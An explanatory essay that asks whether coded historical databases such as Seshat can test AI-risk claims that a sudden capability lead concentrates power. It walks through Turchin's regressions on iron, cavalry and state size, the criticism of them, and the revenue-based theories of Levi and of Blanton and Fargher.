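# Can historical databases test whether sudden gains in capability concentrate power?

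## The claim about AI and power, and how past societies could test it

A coded historical database turns what historians and archaeologists know about past societies into standard variables, such as how many people a state ruled, how many levels of officials it had, and whether its soldiers carried iron weapons. The main one for this subject is the Seshat Global History Databank, which began in 2011 and covers societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. It was built to test theories about the rise and fall of large societies on hundreds of cases at once.

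People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often rely on a theory of history, usually without calling it one. They expect that a sudden gain in military or informational ability could let a few people, or one state, take power and keep it. Nobody can check this for AI systems that do not exist yet. But iron, cavalry and writing were also gains in ability, and the societies that had them left evidence.

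### What the AI literature claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage therefore depends on a capability lead, meaning an ability that one actor has and its rivals lack, rather than on a high level of capability that everyone shares.

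The scenarios also depend on a capability jump, meaning a gain that is fast compared with how quickly institutions change. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

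Readers in the same session looked for precedents, and their exchange is typical of how people argue this question. One cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men and better technology. Others replied that the Spaniards also had hostages, diseases to which they were immune, and many local allies. Someone suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another reader doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace raised a different objection, that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, any small group involved would have found it hard to do so.

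That remark distinguishes which country comes out on top from who decides inside that country, two questions that "world domination" combines. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, keeps them separate from the start in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries that a government could use AI to repress its own citizens without relying, as autocrats do now, on people who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Separately, he worries that a country with a large enough lead in AI could gain power over other countries, which would be "outsmarted at every turn". He reaches the possibility of a global totalitarian dictatorship only by combining the two worries.

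*Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes more of the steps. The first project to automate AI research might pull rapidly ahead of everyone else. Whoever controlled its systems could then use an AI workforce to do what now takes the cooperation of many people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak). The resulting concentration of power would probably be hard to reverse. Hadshar says that seizing one institution, even a government through an AI-enabled coup, would fall short of extreme concentration, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

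In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) expects AI to shift the balance of power within and between nations. He argues that elites put up with democratic institutions because they have always needed workers and soldiers, and that they would lose this reason if machines replaced both. He presents the worst case as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to plan for.

### Three hypotheses

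These authors differ about the mechanism, but their scenarios combine the same three claims. A polity here means any politically independent unit, from a single village to an empire.

1. The *dominance hypothesis*: a capability jump lets one polity conquer or control others.
2. The *concentration hypothesis*: a capability jump puts control of a polity's decisions into the hands of one or a few people, with weak checks on them.
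3. The *persistence hypothesis*: the dominance or concentration that results lasts. Its extreme form is lock-in, where nobody can displace the holders of power, or the values that prevail, for a very long time.

It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these for evidence for another, as an invented case shows. Two hundred farming households in a river valley govern themselves through an assembly. They learn to shoot from horseback a generation before their neighbours, and every household keeps its own horses. Within thirty years they have defeated five neighbouring valleys and collect tribute from them. The dominance hypothesis is true of this valley, but the concentration hypothesis is false because the assembly still votes on war and divides the tribute, and a war leader who ignored the vote would face two hundred households of armed riders. If one family had owned all the horses, the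 same weapon and conquests might well have led to a monarchy. A dataset that recorded only weapons and tribute would not distinguish the two outcomes.

Real cases can be harder to interpret than this. Carvalho mentions the samurai, the most skilled swordsmen in the world, who after the Meiji restoration were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery. This military innovation helped to eliminate an armed elite, but we can't tell from that alone whether power then passed into more hands or fewer.

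### How Seshat turns a society into data

Much of the statistical work on large-scale history uses the Seshat database. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of cliodynamics, the mathematical study of history, lists eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat.

Nobody can code every society that ever existed, so the project began with a sample of places. According to Seshat's *How we work*, the team divided the world into ten regions and picked three "natural geographic areas" in each, of about 100 by 100 km. Complex societies arose early in one area (such as Egypt), late in another (such as the Ghanaian coast), and at some point in between in the third (such as the inland delta of the Niger). The original 30 areas later became 35. The team has since added neighbouring societies, but the military study described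 below is still based on the 35 areas.

For each area, the team then identifies the polity that held it at every century mark, going back as far as the scholarship allows, up to about 10,000 years. That polity serves as the area's record for that century. Seshat's *Code book* calls for splitting long-lived states into stretches of two or three centuries, so Rome appears as six polities, from the Regal period to the Dominate. Where dozens of small villages or chiefdoms shared an area, coders describe a typical one and call it a quasi-polity.

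A series of this kind tracks a place, which matters for the dominance hypothesis. When an area's military score jumps, its inhabitants may have adopted new weapons, or outsiders who already had them may have conquered the inhabitants. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied the spread of military technology using records from 373 polities in the 35 areas, but left distinguishing adoption from conquest to future work.

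Research assistants do the first round of coding by reading the scholarly literature and filling in the variables. Historians and archaeologists then check and correct the entries, and a review board goes over them again. Where possible, the team avoids grading societies on a scale and instead records numbers, such as an estimated population, or features that a coder can mark "present" or "absent".

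Much of the code book covers how to record uncertainty. A coder who has no direct evidence but has good grounds for a guess writes "inferred present" or "inferred absent". In the code book's example, a country that built in wood and moved goods overland across large rivers probably had bridges, even if no source mentions one and none survives. Only an expert may enter "unknown", after concluding that the evidence cannot settle the matter. An assistant may write only "suspected unknown". For uncertain numbers, coders enter a range in square brackets that should contain the true value with 90 percent probability.

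Curly brackets mark disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert dates a state's first professional officers to 150 BCE and another to 90 BCE. The record then shows "absent" before 150 BCE, "present" after 90 BCE, and both values for the sixty years in between. An analyst can run the statistics under each reading and see whether the result changes.

### One crossbow, from book to number

The Eastern Han Empire ruled China from 25 to 220 CE. Its entry in Seshat's *Section: Projectiles* quotes a 1995 book by Peers, who wrote that the crossbow was the weapon the sources mention most often and that it was often credited for the Han army's superiority. The coded value is "present", with the tag "confident".

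The sentence about the Han army's superiority is not used from here on. "Present" becomes a one in the crossbow column, which is one of 46 columns of ones and zeros for military technologies. Turchin and colleagues combined these columns into six categories: metals, projectiles (which include the crossbow), hand-held weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. They then combined the categories into a single score, MilTech, which stands for the variety and sophistication of the military technologies in use. The Han crossbow is therefore a small part of the Middle Yellow River Valley's score for 100 and 200 CE.

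Other entries in the same column rest on less evidence. For Iceland, the first mention of a crossbow dates from the late 12th century, and the expert calls 1100 "a reasonable educated guess" for its arrival. The database lists the crossbow as "absent" up to 1100 and "present" from 1101, and both entries are tagged "confident", like the Han one. For the Kidarite Kingdom in Central Asia, the value is "present", tagged as inferred, and the only explanation is that the polities before and after it had crossbows. That is a sensible guess, but the entry cannot reveal a gap or a late arrival because the coder assumed continuity. Historians dispute how much damage such entries do, but anyone can at least check the reasoning, which is given next to the code.

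### Why snapshots cannot show what came first

Anthropologists were comparing hundreds of societies long before Seshat. Basava, François and Whitehouse (2023), in *The Benefits and Challenges of Linked Datasets for Cliodynamics and Comparative Anthropology*, describe the three collections that anthropologists have used most. The Human Relations Area Files contain digitised ethnographies of more than 360 cultures, which researchers search and code themselves. The Ethnographic Atlas, which the anthropologist George Murdock published in 1967, comes already coded; it began with 862 societies and now has 1,264, according to *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity*. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample has 186 societies, which its compilers chose to have as little shared history as possible. But Dow and Eff found in 2008 that, on many of its variables, neighbouring societies and those with related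 languages resembled each other more than independent cases should.

The Atlas and the Standard Sample describe each society at one moment, the "ethnographic present" of the fieldwork, which is mostly in the 19th or 20th century. Basava and colleagues call them snapshots. If such a sample showed kings in most societies with cavalry and in few without it, cavalry might have led to kings, or kings might have come first and been the only ones who could afford cavalry. A conqueror might also have brought both, or both might have grown out of a third factor, such as a rich grain harvest. All of these histories would produce the same table, and adding more societies would not help tell them apart. Finding out which came first requires data on the same place at several dates, which Seshat's century-by-century records provide.

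### Reading a lagged regression

The usual tool for such records is the lagged regression, a model that predicts a variable at one time step from its own past and from the past of other variables. The one that Turchin and colleagues fitted works in steps of 100 years. Stripped down, it looks like this:

MilTech now = *a* + *b* × (MilTech a century ago) + *g* × (IronCav a century ago) + … + error

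IronCav marks whether iron metallurgy and cavalry had reached the area. The computer chooses *a*, *b* and *g* to bring the predictions as close as possible to the recorded scores. If *g* is clearly above zero, areas with iron and cavalry tended to have a higher MilTech score a century later than other areas that started from the same level. In the published model, with all variables on a common scale, *b* is 1.043 and *g* is 0.047. Military technology in any century was mostly what it had been the century before. The effect of iron and cavalry is small at each step, but it can add up when each century builds on the last.

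R² measures how well the predictions fit. Take the laziest possible guess, which is to give every area the average score in every century, and add up the squares of the errors. Then do the same for the model's predictions. R² is the share of the squared error that the model gets rid of:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of the average)

An R² of 0 means that the model predicts no better than the average, and 1 means that it predicts every score exactly. Turchin and colleagues report an R² of 0.96, but a good deal of that is inertia. In the same way, a child's height at ten predicts their height at eleven very well, even if we don't know why children grow. When the researchers removed the terms for past technology and shared cultural history, R² fell to 0.72, with the remaining fit coming from world population, closeness to the Silk Routes, iron and cavalry, and farm yields.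 That is still high, but some of these factors rose over the millennia along with military technology, and two quantities that both rise over time will correlate fairly well whether or not one causes the other.

Measuring the predictor a century earlier rules out the possibility that the supposed effect came before its cause, but it does not prove causation. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors may only be correlated with the true causes, which nobody has coded. To guard against this, they tested several other variables, including the size of the polity and the sophistication of its government. Neither of these two had a consistent effect on later military technology.

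Their equation has technology as the outcome, but to test the hypotheses about power, researchers need to use it as a predictor. For the dominance hypothesis, the outcome has to be conquests or, failing that, the size of polities, which Seshat has recorded from early on. For the concentration hypothesis, researchers need a measure of who made the decisions and what could stop them, which is much harder to infer from a ruin or a chronicle than the presence of a crossbow. For the persistence hypothesis, they need to know when a regime began and ended, and to decide what counts as the same regime.

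## The case that military innovations built large, hierarchical states

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history and helped to found Seshat, has spent about two decades developing a version of the dominance hypothesis. He argues that competition between polities, mostly through war, is the main reason nearly everyone now lives in a large state, and that new weapons determined how quickly such states developed. His case combines a theory of why war should favour large, well-organized polities with statistical evidence, most of it from Seshat.

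### Why war would favour large states

Large states are always at risk of falling apart, because many of the people who run them would gain by leaving. Turchin, in *Multilevel Selection II* (2026), gives the example of a provincial ruler who dislikes taking orders from the king and would rather keep the province's taxes than share them with the capital. If most provincial rulers secede, the king cannot coerce them all, and the kingdom breaks up. This has happened many times, but over the past 10,000 years larger polities have tended to replace smaller ones.

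Turchin attributes the trend to war between polities, which larger ones tend to win because, other things being equal, they are stronger. A duchy that secedes keeps its taxes, but it may lose a war to a neighbour that stayed whole. He calls the theory cultural multilevel selection, by analogy with biology, because selection acts on both whole polities and the groups inside them, often in opposite directions. States in a region grow or split depending on which level of selection is stronger.

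New weapons increase the pressure on polities from outside by making war deadlier. Defeat becomes more likely to end a polity's existence, so badly organized polities disappear faster. The survivors are larger, more centralized and better at making their members cooperate. Not every loser has to be conquered. *Tempo and mode in cultural macroevolution* (2021), by Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets, also includes cultural exchange and the selective imitation of other polities in this process.

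Turchin argues that large states are hierarchical, with many levels of administration, because conquerors assembled them from smaller polities that survived as provinces and districts. His example is France. Before the Roman conquest, Gaul had many tribes, most of them in confederations. The Romans turned the tribes into about 300 districts and the confederations into about 60 larger units. When the Carolingian empire collapsed in the ninth century, it split first into France, Germany and Lotharingia. France then split into duchies, the duchies into counties, and some of the counties into the territories of single castles. The Capetian kings had to reassemble France from the bottom up, taking one castle after another and installing loyal men in each.

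Turchin, Currie, Turner and Gavrilets first tested the theory in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), using a simulation of Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The intensity of war in the model depended on rugged terrain and on the historical spread of technologies such as chariots and cavalry. They compared where and when large states appeared in the model with the historical record. A critic asked in a letter to the journal whether the spread of horse-related weapons really explained the pattern, and Turchin and his colleagues replied. In a blog post, *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?* (2014), the critic wrote that they had misunderstood the objection and partly blamed the journal's limit of 500 words a side.

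The historian Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, is more impressed by this kind of work. He credits a later simulation by James Bennett with reproducing state formation across the same landmass quite faithfully, using very few parameters and no information about individual leaders. A successful simulation shows that a mechanism could have produced the pattern. Researchers have to compare mechanisms on the same data to find out whether others would do as well or better, and the Seshat studies were designed to do this.

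### What MilTech measures and what drives it

The theory is about the intensity of war, which is hard to observe in the distant past. The Seshat team defined 17 indicators of how much harm wars did to people, groups and polities, but could not find the information for many societies. They used MilTech, with its 46 variables in six groups, as a proxy instead, reasoning that people pay for expensive armour and walls when their neighbours threaten them. Among polities with good information on both, the correlation between MilTech and the severity of war was above 0.9, which is reassuring, although this checks the proxy only against the best-documented wars.

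Among the 46 variables, a weapon is scored one if there is evidence that the society used it and zero otherwise, even if people there probably knew of it. The six group scores are so closely correlated that a single dimension captures 75 percent of their variation. One wrong entry for a crossbow therefore has little effect, because the other variables compensate for it. A thin archaeological record would be a more serious problem, because it lowers all six scores at once.

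If large states produced better weapons, and not the other way round, a correlation between the two would say little about the theory. This is why the 2021 study by Turchin and colleagues, which treated MilTech as the outcome, matters for the argument. They started from a model that the economist Michael Kremer and others had proposed for technology in general:

d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*

Here *T* is the level of technology, *N* is the world population and *k* is a constant. More people means more potential inventors, and more existing technology gives each of them more to build on. If both double, technology grows four times as fast. The model treats the whole world as one pool of ideas, though for most of history inventions made in China did not reach Peru. Turchin and colleagues therefore added a measure of how close each area was to the Silk Routes, the trade network that linked eastern and western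 Eurasia.

All of these factors helped predict the next century's MilTech. World population had a coefficient of 0.039, not far below the 0.047 for iron and cavalry. Speaking a language related to that of well-armed societies came next at 0.037, then closeness to the Silk Routes at 0.027 and farm yields at 0.020. The effect of farm yields disappeared in some further checks.

The analysis risks circularity because MilTech includes metals and transport animals, and IronCav covers iron and horses. However, the results were essentially the same when the MilTech score included only projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour and fortifications.

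They also found that the first areas to share at least ten specific military technologies with another area did so between 3000 and 2500 BCE. More areas joined them later, and latecomers tended to speed up until they caught up with the leaders. A polity with a high MilTech score therefore often had no capability lead, because its rivals scored high too.

Turchin and colleagues found that a polity's size and government had no detectable effect on its military technology, so they conclude that the technology came to each state almost entirely from outside. This is plausible for the period, because stateless societies could make individual weapons and armour as easily as empires could, and cavalry began with stateless people on the steppe. However, MilTech correlates more strongly with the size and sophistication of polities than with the calendar date. If MilTech and the polity changed within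 the same century, the test cannot show which changed first, because its model moves in steps of 100 years.

### Seventeen explanations on the same data

In the main test of the theory, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, put military technology on the other side of the equation, as a possible cause. They used the same number of polities as in 2021, 373, dated between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, and tried to predict three outcomes:

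- *Scale* combines a polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement. It is logarithmic, so each extra point means a tenfold increase. A score of 3 corresponds to about 1,000 people and a score of 6 to about a million.
- *Hier* is the average number of levels in the army, the administration and the settlement pattern (such as village, town and capital).
- *Gov* counts 11 features of specialized government, such as full-time bureaucrats, professional judges and a formal legal code, and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1.

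None of the three directly records who made the decisions. The 17 variables considered as possible causes represent the main theories of how states arose.

| Theory | Variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farming made large states possible | Yield per hectare; years since farming became common | Positive for all three outcomes, though the age of farming had no significant effect on Gov |
| States grew because they provided useful services | Infrastructure; irrigation; largest city; markets; money; information systems | No consistent effect |
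| Large groups need more government | Population; territory | No consistent effect |
| Elites built states to protect their position | Social classes; levels of hierarchy; cereal crops | No consistent effect |
| Religion held large groups together or kept them down | Belief in moralizing supernatural punishment; human sacrifice | No consistent effect |
| War between polities favoured large states | MilTech; IronCav | IronCav was the strongest predictor of all three outcomes; MilTech was positive for all three, but significant only for Hier and Gov |

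The researchers did not choose in advance which variables to combine. Each of the 17 can be in the model or out of it, which gives 2 to the power of 17, or 131,072, possible combinations, and they had a computer fit them all. To compare the results they used the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

*L* is the probability of the observed data under the model, and *k* is the number of coefficients in the model. A better fit lowers the score and each extra coefficient raises it, so the lowest score is best. By convention, a model that scores more than 10 points above the best one has essentially no support.

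Turchin and colleagues also tested the theory that states grew because they provided useful services. They looked for the best models that combined farming with roads, markets, money and the other public functions but left out war. These models scored 23 to 63 points worse than the best models overall, depending on the outcome. By the usual conversion, even a 23-point gap makes the worse model about 100,000 times less likely than the better one.

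That figure describes the variables, though, and each variable stands in for a theory. IronCav comes from maps of when iron and mounted warfare reached each region, which archaeologists have studied closely. The infrastructure score depends on whether coders found evidence of features such as postal stations and food stores. If IronCav is more accurate than the infrastructure score, the war model has an advantage even if both theories are equally true. The researchers say they put similar effort into coding the variables for war and for public functions, but that does not guarantee that the variables are equally accurate.

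The measures for theories about conflict within societies were even weaker. The archaeologist Robert Drennan proposed that chiefdoms began with differences in wealth inside a single village. In his account, poorer people moved there and became dependent on the rich, who then absorbed neighbouring villages to gain more dependents. The variable for this theory has only three values (no classes, two classes, and three or more), so it could miss most of what Drennan describes.

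The models fit well, with R² between 0.89 and 0.92 for the three outcomes. Without the terms for the outcome's own past, R² was between 0.58 and 0.71. The difference comes from inertia, as it did for MilTech. The researchers also left out one of the ten world regions at a time, fitted the model to the other nine, and predicted the missing one. The predictions were about as good as the original fit (0.88 to 0.91), so the result does not depend on any single region. However, inertia also improves these predictions, because the models still include the outcome's past.

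Centuries from the same place are not independent, so the researchers ran a further check that randomly redrew whole histories of areas instead of single data points. They did this 10,000 times in all, using 20 versions of the dataset with missing and disputed entries filled in differently. IronCav remained a strong predictor of all three outcomes.

The study's own researchers have expressed different levels of confidence in it. In Complexity Science Hub's 2022 press release, *The Seshat project helps to single out those theories on socio-political evolution*, Turchin says the goal is to rule out "once and for all" ideas that fail against the record. In the article, he and his colleagues call their specific results tentative. As in the 2021 study, they warn of causes that nobody has coded, and they say the only remedy is to code more variables and run the analysis again.

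### What the equation predicts

For Scale, Turchin and colleagues published the fitted equation, so anyone can see how large the effect of iron and cavalry is supposed to be:

Scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 Scale − 0.04 Scale² + 0.10 Agri + 0.00002 AgriLag + 0.16 IronCav + random error

Agri is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, and AgriLag is the number of years since farming became common. IronCav is 0 in a region with neither iron nor cavalry, 1 with one of them and 2 with both. The equation omits MilTech because it added too little to the prediction of Scale.

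On their own, the two Scale terms pull a polity's score toward 5. They leave a score of 5 unchanged, since 1.2 × 5 − 0.04 × 25 = 5, but raise a score of 4 to 4.16 and lower a score of 7 to 6.44. Small polities therefore tend to grow and very large ones tend to shrink, and the other terms determine where the score settles.

Take a region with a yield of one tonne per hectare, and hold the age of farming at 3,000 years to keep things simple. Without iron and cavalry, the fixed terms add up to −0.24 + 0.10 + 0.06 = −0.08. Scale stops changing when next century's value equals this century's:

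Scale = −0.08 + 1.2 Scale − 0.04 Scale²

The stable upper solution is about 4.56, or some 36,000 people. When iron and cavalry arrive together, IronCav goes from 0 to 2, which raises the fixed terms by 0.32, to +0.24, and the stable solution to exactly 6, or a million people. Because the scale is logarithmic, this gain of 1.44 points is roughly a 27-fold increase in size. An extra tonne of grain per hectare would have raised the stable solution only to about 5.1, a three- to fourfold increase.

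The polity does not get there at once. Without the random error, it would grow like this:

| Centuries after iron and cavalry arrive | Scale | Approximate population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.56 | 36,000 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 76,000 |
| 2 | 5.14 | 140,000 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 230,000 |
| 4 | 5.52 | 330,000 |
| 10 | 5.93 | 850,000 |

The polity's size doubles in the first century, and about two thirds of the rise in Scale is complete after four centuries. The last third takes much longer because growth slows as the polity approaches its new resting point.

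The figure of 27 is rough because the published coefficients are rounded. The 1.2 could stand for anything between 1.15 and 1.25. With the other numbers unchanged, the gain in size would be large across that range, from about 71-fold at 1.15 to about 15-fold at 1.25.

A polity of a million people is also far smaller than a great empire, because the equation describes the typical polity that held an area, and great empires were exceptions even in their own time. To simulate these empires, Turchin and colleagues ran the equation many times with random errors and tracked the largest polities, as they had tracked the average of the three largest in the historical data. When they introduced iron and cavalry, the largest polities grew for several centuries and then fluctuated around a higher level. The historical curve has a similar shape. It rises in the third millennium BCE, stalls in the second,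 rises steeply in the first, and then fluctuates for about 1,500 years. The match is encouraging, but it is not an independent test, because the researchers estimated the equation from the same history.

### From cavalry to empire in three or four centuries

Turchin and colleagues describe the past 5,000 years as a series of such steps, each beginning with new weapons. Bronze weapons spread in Africa and Eurasia from about 3000 BCE. Akkad in Mesopotamia and the Old Kingdom in Egypt then became the first states larger than 100,000 square kilometres. The next step began with war chariots, which carried archers with powerful composite bows. The Hittite state in Anatolia and the Shang state in China were about ten times larger than earlier states, and New Kingdom Egypt passed a million square kilometres, the researchers' threshold for a megaempire. These Bronze Age empires later collapsed.

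Horse riding and iron spread from about 1000 BCE, and the largest empires grew to more than 3 million square kilometres. They stayed near that size for almost two millennia, until gunpowder and the European colonial empires arrived.

In each major part of Eurasia, the first megaempires of this kind appeared three or four centuries after cavalry. The interval between iron and megaempires varied much more, which suggests that cavalry was more important. The regression could not separate their effects, because the two spread at nearly the same times and places. The colonial empires also appeared three or four centuries after effective gunpowder weapons. The equation gives about the same speed, with two thirds of the growth complete after four centuries.

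Large states took far longer to appear after the adoption of farming. The most common interval between adoption and the first state of more than 100,000 square kilometres was 2,000 years. In 23 percent of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, no such state had formed by 1500 CE. Turchin and colleagues conclude that farming was necessary for large states but not sufficient.

Three or four centuries is fast by comparison, but it is more than ten human generations. By the time a megaempire arose in a region, the commanders who first put soldiers on horseback there were long dead, and their neighbours' descendants had horses too. Some cases were much quicker, such as Hawaii, where one ruler united the islands soon after Western arms became available. But the general pattern fits a slow version of the dominance hypothesis, in which a weapon spreads to many polities, war becomes more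 dangerous for all of them, and centuries of fighting leave fewer and larger states. The AI scenarios instead involve a decisive advantage, where the first actor to gain the new ability wins before anyone else can copy it.

### The Great Holocene Transformation and its critics

In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin (2025) turned these results into a general account of the past 10,000 years, in which competition between societies made them larger and better organized. According to Turchin, this process produced oppression and inequality, but also the institutions and ideologies that allow millions of strangers to cooperate and that improve their welfare. In announcing the book, he called the 2022 study the crowning achievement of the Seshat work and the last piece he needed before he could start writing in earnest. He also acknowledged that cultural multilevel selection is still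 a controversial theory.

The journal *Cliodynamics* published a forum on the book in 2026. One review, *Battling Conceptual Inertia*, praises the book as a milestone but doubts that Seshat's measures of governance and inequality capture how power was distributed within states. Other critics focused on the link between war and the growth of states. The issue contains no reply from Turchin.

*Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* compares his conclusions with other databases, in particular the Chiefdom Datasets Project of the University of Pittsburgh. Chiefdoms are the small, centralized polities from which many early states grew. Seshat's records are often thinnest at this stage, since a coder may have to describe one typical chiefdom to represent dozens. The review accepts that military revolutions mattered, but it counts among them the decimal system of the steppe nomads, who organized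 their forces in tens, hundreds and thousands. A list of weapons, armour and animals would not record this organizational innovation. The review concludes that the data, despite their limitations, support the view that states formed in various ways and for several reasons. War could still be the most common driver on this view, but not the path that every state followed.

In *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, an essay in the same journal issue, the economist Galor (2026) disagrees with Turchin about the effects of war. He thinks that how people got their food and the environments they lived in had made some populations readier to cooperate than others long before large states existed. In his view, conflict strengthened that readiness where it was present and helped large institutions to form, but elsewhere it deepened divisions and made polities more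 fragile.

Turchin also expects states to break up often, but in his theory a greater outside threat makes a breakup less likely, while in Galor's it can make one more likely. The published equation cannot settle this because it has a single coefficient for iron and cavalry (IronCav) in all regions. A value of 0.16 could mean that they had a similar effect everywhere, or it could be the average of a large effect in some regions and a negative one in others. To distinguish these, researchers would need to measure how cooperative each society was before the horses arrived and let the effect of IronCav vary with that measure.

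The Inca empire is the hardest case for the theory. Turchin and colleagues discuss it together with the Aztecs, who had effective weapons, including bows and stone-bladed broadswords, and a capital of at least 150,000 people. Yet the Aztecs controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, which the researchers attribute mainly to having to move troops and supplies on foot. They write that it is probably no coincidence that the Incas, who built the only megaempire in the Americas, lived where people had domesticated the llama.

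Scheidel is not persuaded, though he is largely sympathetic to the project and would like more historians to take part in it. He says that llamas do little to explain how such a large and diverse empire came about, and that this problem was already visible in the 2022 study, which "papered over" it.

The equation for Scale supports his objection. Llamas count towards MilTech as transport animals, but the equation doesn't include MilTech. The Incas had neither iron nor cavalry, so their IronCav score is 0, and the equation gives them the same resting point as any other society with similar farming and no horses. It can account for their empire only as a very large random error.

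The Incas built a megaempire without cavalry, and they are an awkward exception because the estimate of cavalry's effect depends on societies like theirs. Turchin and colleagues say that they could make this estimate only because their sample includes societies without cavalry, most crucially those of the Americas before the Spanish brought horses. Turchin could answer that a statistical theory allows for exceptions. Scheidel also notes that the book itself admits to leaving out causes that work over shorter periods, and the rise of the Incas may have depended on those.

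## The case that public finance decided who held power

Turchin's equations don't include who gives the orders at the top of a state or whether anyone can refuse them. Some political scientists and archaeologists have studied this directly, and they think it depends mostly on where a government gets its money. Rulers who live on the population's taxes and labour have to bargain with it, so they have more reason to share power than rulers who have their own silver mine or trade route.

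If this is right, a new weapon changes how concentrated power is mainly through its effect on revenue, and the same weapon could lead to a king in one place and a council in another.

### Why rulers who need taxes would share power

The political scientist Margaret Levi set out the theory in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), with cases that include Republican Rome, medieval France and England, and the first British income tax. She assumes that all rulers want as much revenue as they can get, and calls this predatory rule. How much they get depends on the bargaining power of rulers and subjects, the cost of assessing and collecting taxes, and how long the rulers expect to stay in power. A predatory ruler in this sense need not be a tyrant. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on classical Athens, applies the theory to a city whose politicians had to bargain with a poor majority.

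Two invented kings need the same income. The first owns a silver mine, where 200 slaves work and 100 soldiers stand guard. He only has to keep the soldiers happy. The second king collects a sack of grain from each of 20,000 farming households. They can hide grain, grow less of it or move to another kingdom, and he cannot afford to put a soldier in every barn. He spends much less if most households pay without being forced.

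Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. People pay if they expect something in return and can see that their neighbours are paying too, so the state needs to punish only the few who cheat. But taxpayers have to believe the king's promises, so he may accept checks on himself, such as a council that sees the accounts or a court that hears complaints about his officials. Both kings could have the same number of subjects and the same weapons. Carvalho similarly argues that elites tolerate democracy because they need workers and soldiers.

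Researchers in this tradition call the first king's income external financing and the second king's internal financing. The names are slightly misleading. A mine in the middle of the country counts as external if the ruler owns it, and so does a slave estate next to the palace, because the people who work there have no bargaining power. Income from long-distance trade routes and war booty is external too. Internal revenue includes taxes on land and crops, market fees and compulsory labour.

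The theory implies that the most despotic rulers tended to leave their subjects alone, because they needed little from them. States that gave commoners more of a say also taxed them more heavily and employed many officials to count and watch them. The archaeologist Michael E. Smith (2014), in *Why haven't you read Blanton & Fargher (2008)?*, says this surprised him. Measuring the concentration of power by how closely a state controlled ordinary people would therefore rank states in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

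### Thirty states, from Bakitara to Athens

The anthropologists Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher found the theory promising but thought its supporters relied on too few cases, most of them European. For their book *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States* (2008), they spent nearly a year looking for states that historians and ethnographers had described in enough detail. They chose 30, ten of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

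They classed each state's revenue as mainly external, mainly internal or mixed, and scored the state on three scales. The first covers public goods, such as roads, water supplies and protection from crime. The second, bureaucratization, covers whether people could complain about officials and whether officials earned a salary. The third, control over the ruler, includes whether anyone could judge or remove the ruler and what limited the ruler's use of resources. The totals range from 23.5 for Bakitara, a 19th-century kingdom in what is now Uganda, to 52 for classical Athens.

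A state could score well without elections. Among the Lozi of western Zambia, the leading councillor was always a commoner, and he alone on the council was expected to rebuke the king in private. Ming China had a separate branch of government that inspected officials and collected complaints about them.

Blanton and Fargher (2009), in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, report that internal or mixed revenue had a correlation of 0.79 with public goods, 0.61 with bureaucratization and 0.44 with control over the ruler. Squaring these gives R² values of about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.19. The figure for control over the ruler is the lowest, and it matters most for the concentration hypothesis. A king who depends on taxes may build roads and pay his officials properly without letting anyone overrule him.

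Some cases contradict the theory. Tibet lived mainly on internal revenue but scored 6, the lowest possible, for control over the ruler. Lamu, a trading town on the Swahili coast, had mainly external revenue and scored 14.5 out of 18, as high as Ming China. States with mixed revenue averaged 12.0, and those with mainly internal revenue averaged 11.0. This difference is well within chance, but the theory predicts that states with mainly internal revenue would score higher. The publisher's summary of the book also identifies control over rulers as the area where the results did not fully fit the theory.

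Smith called the book the most important work on premodern politics in decades. One of his readers, a specialist in a region the book covers, said that most of its sources for the region were badly out of date. Smith replied that old publications can contain good data and that specialists often don't help. In a similar project of his, at least three experts had failed to answer a question about Buddhist monasteries in Tang China, so his team had to guess.

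### Scoring a government from its ruins

In the next large study, the specialists themselves were in charge of the coding. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) compares 40 observations of 31 polities. Each observation covers one capital or main centre in one period. Rome appears seven times, and Angkor in Cambodia and two Mesoamerican centres appear twice each.

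Many of these places left little or no writing about how they were governed, so the researchers chose 27 proxies, most of which an archaeologist can answer with yes or no. A 1 always means more autocratic and a 0 more collective, and some proxies allow 0.5. The proxies are grouped under six questions:

- Where did leaders make the important decisions?
- Who made them?
- Were there institutional checks on the rulers?
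- Did monuments, art and inscriptions focus on the ruler?
- Could ordinary people gather and take part?
- Could they get information about what the government was doing?

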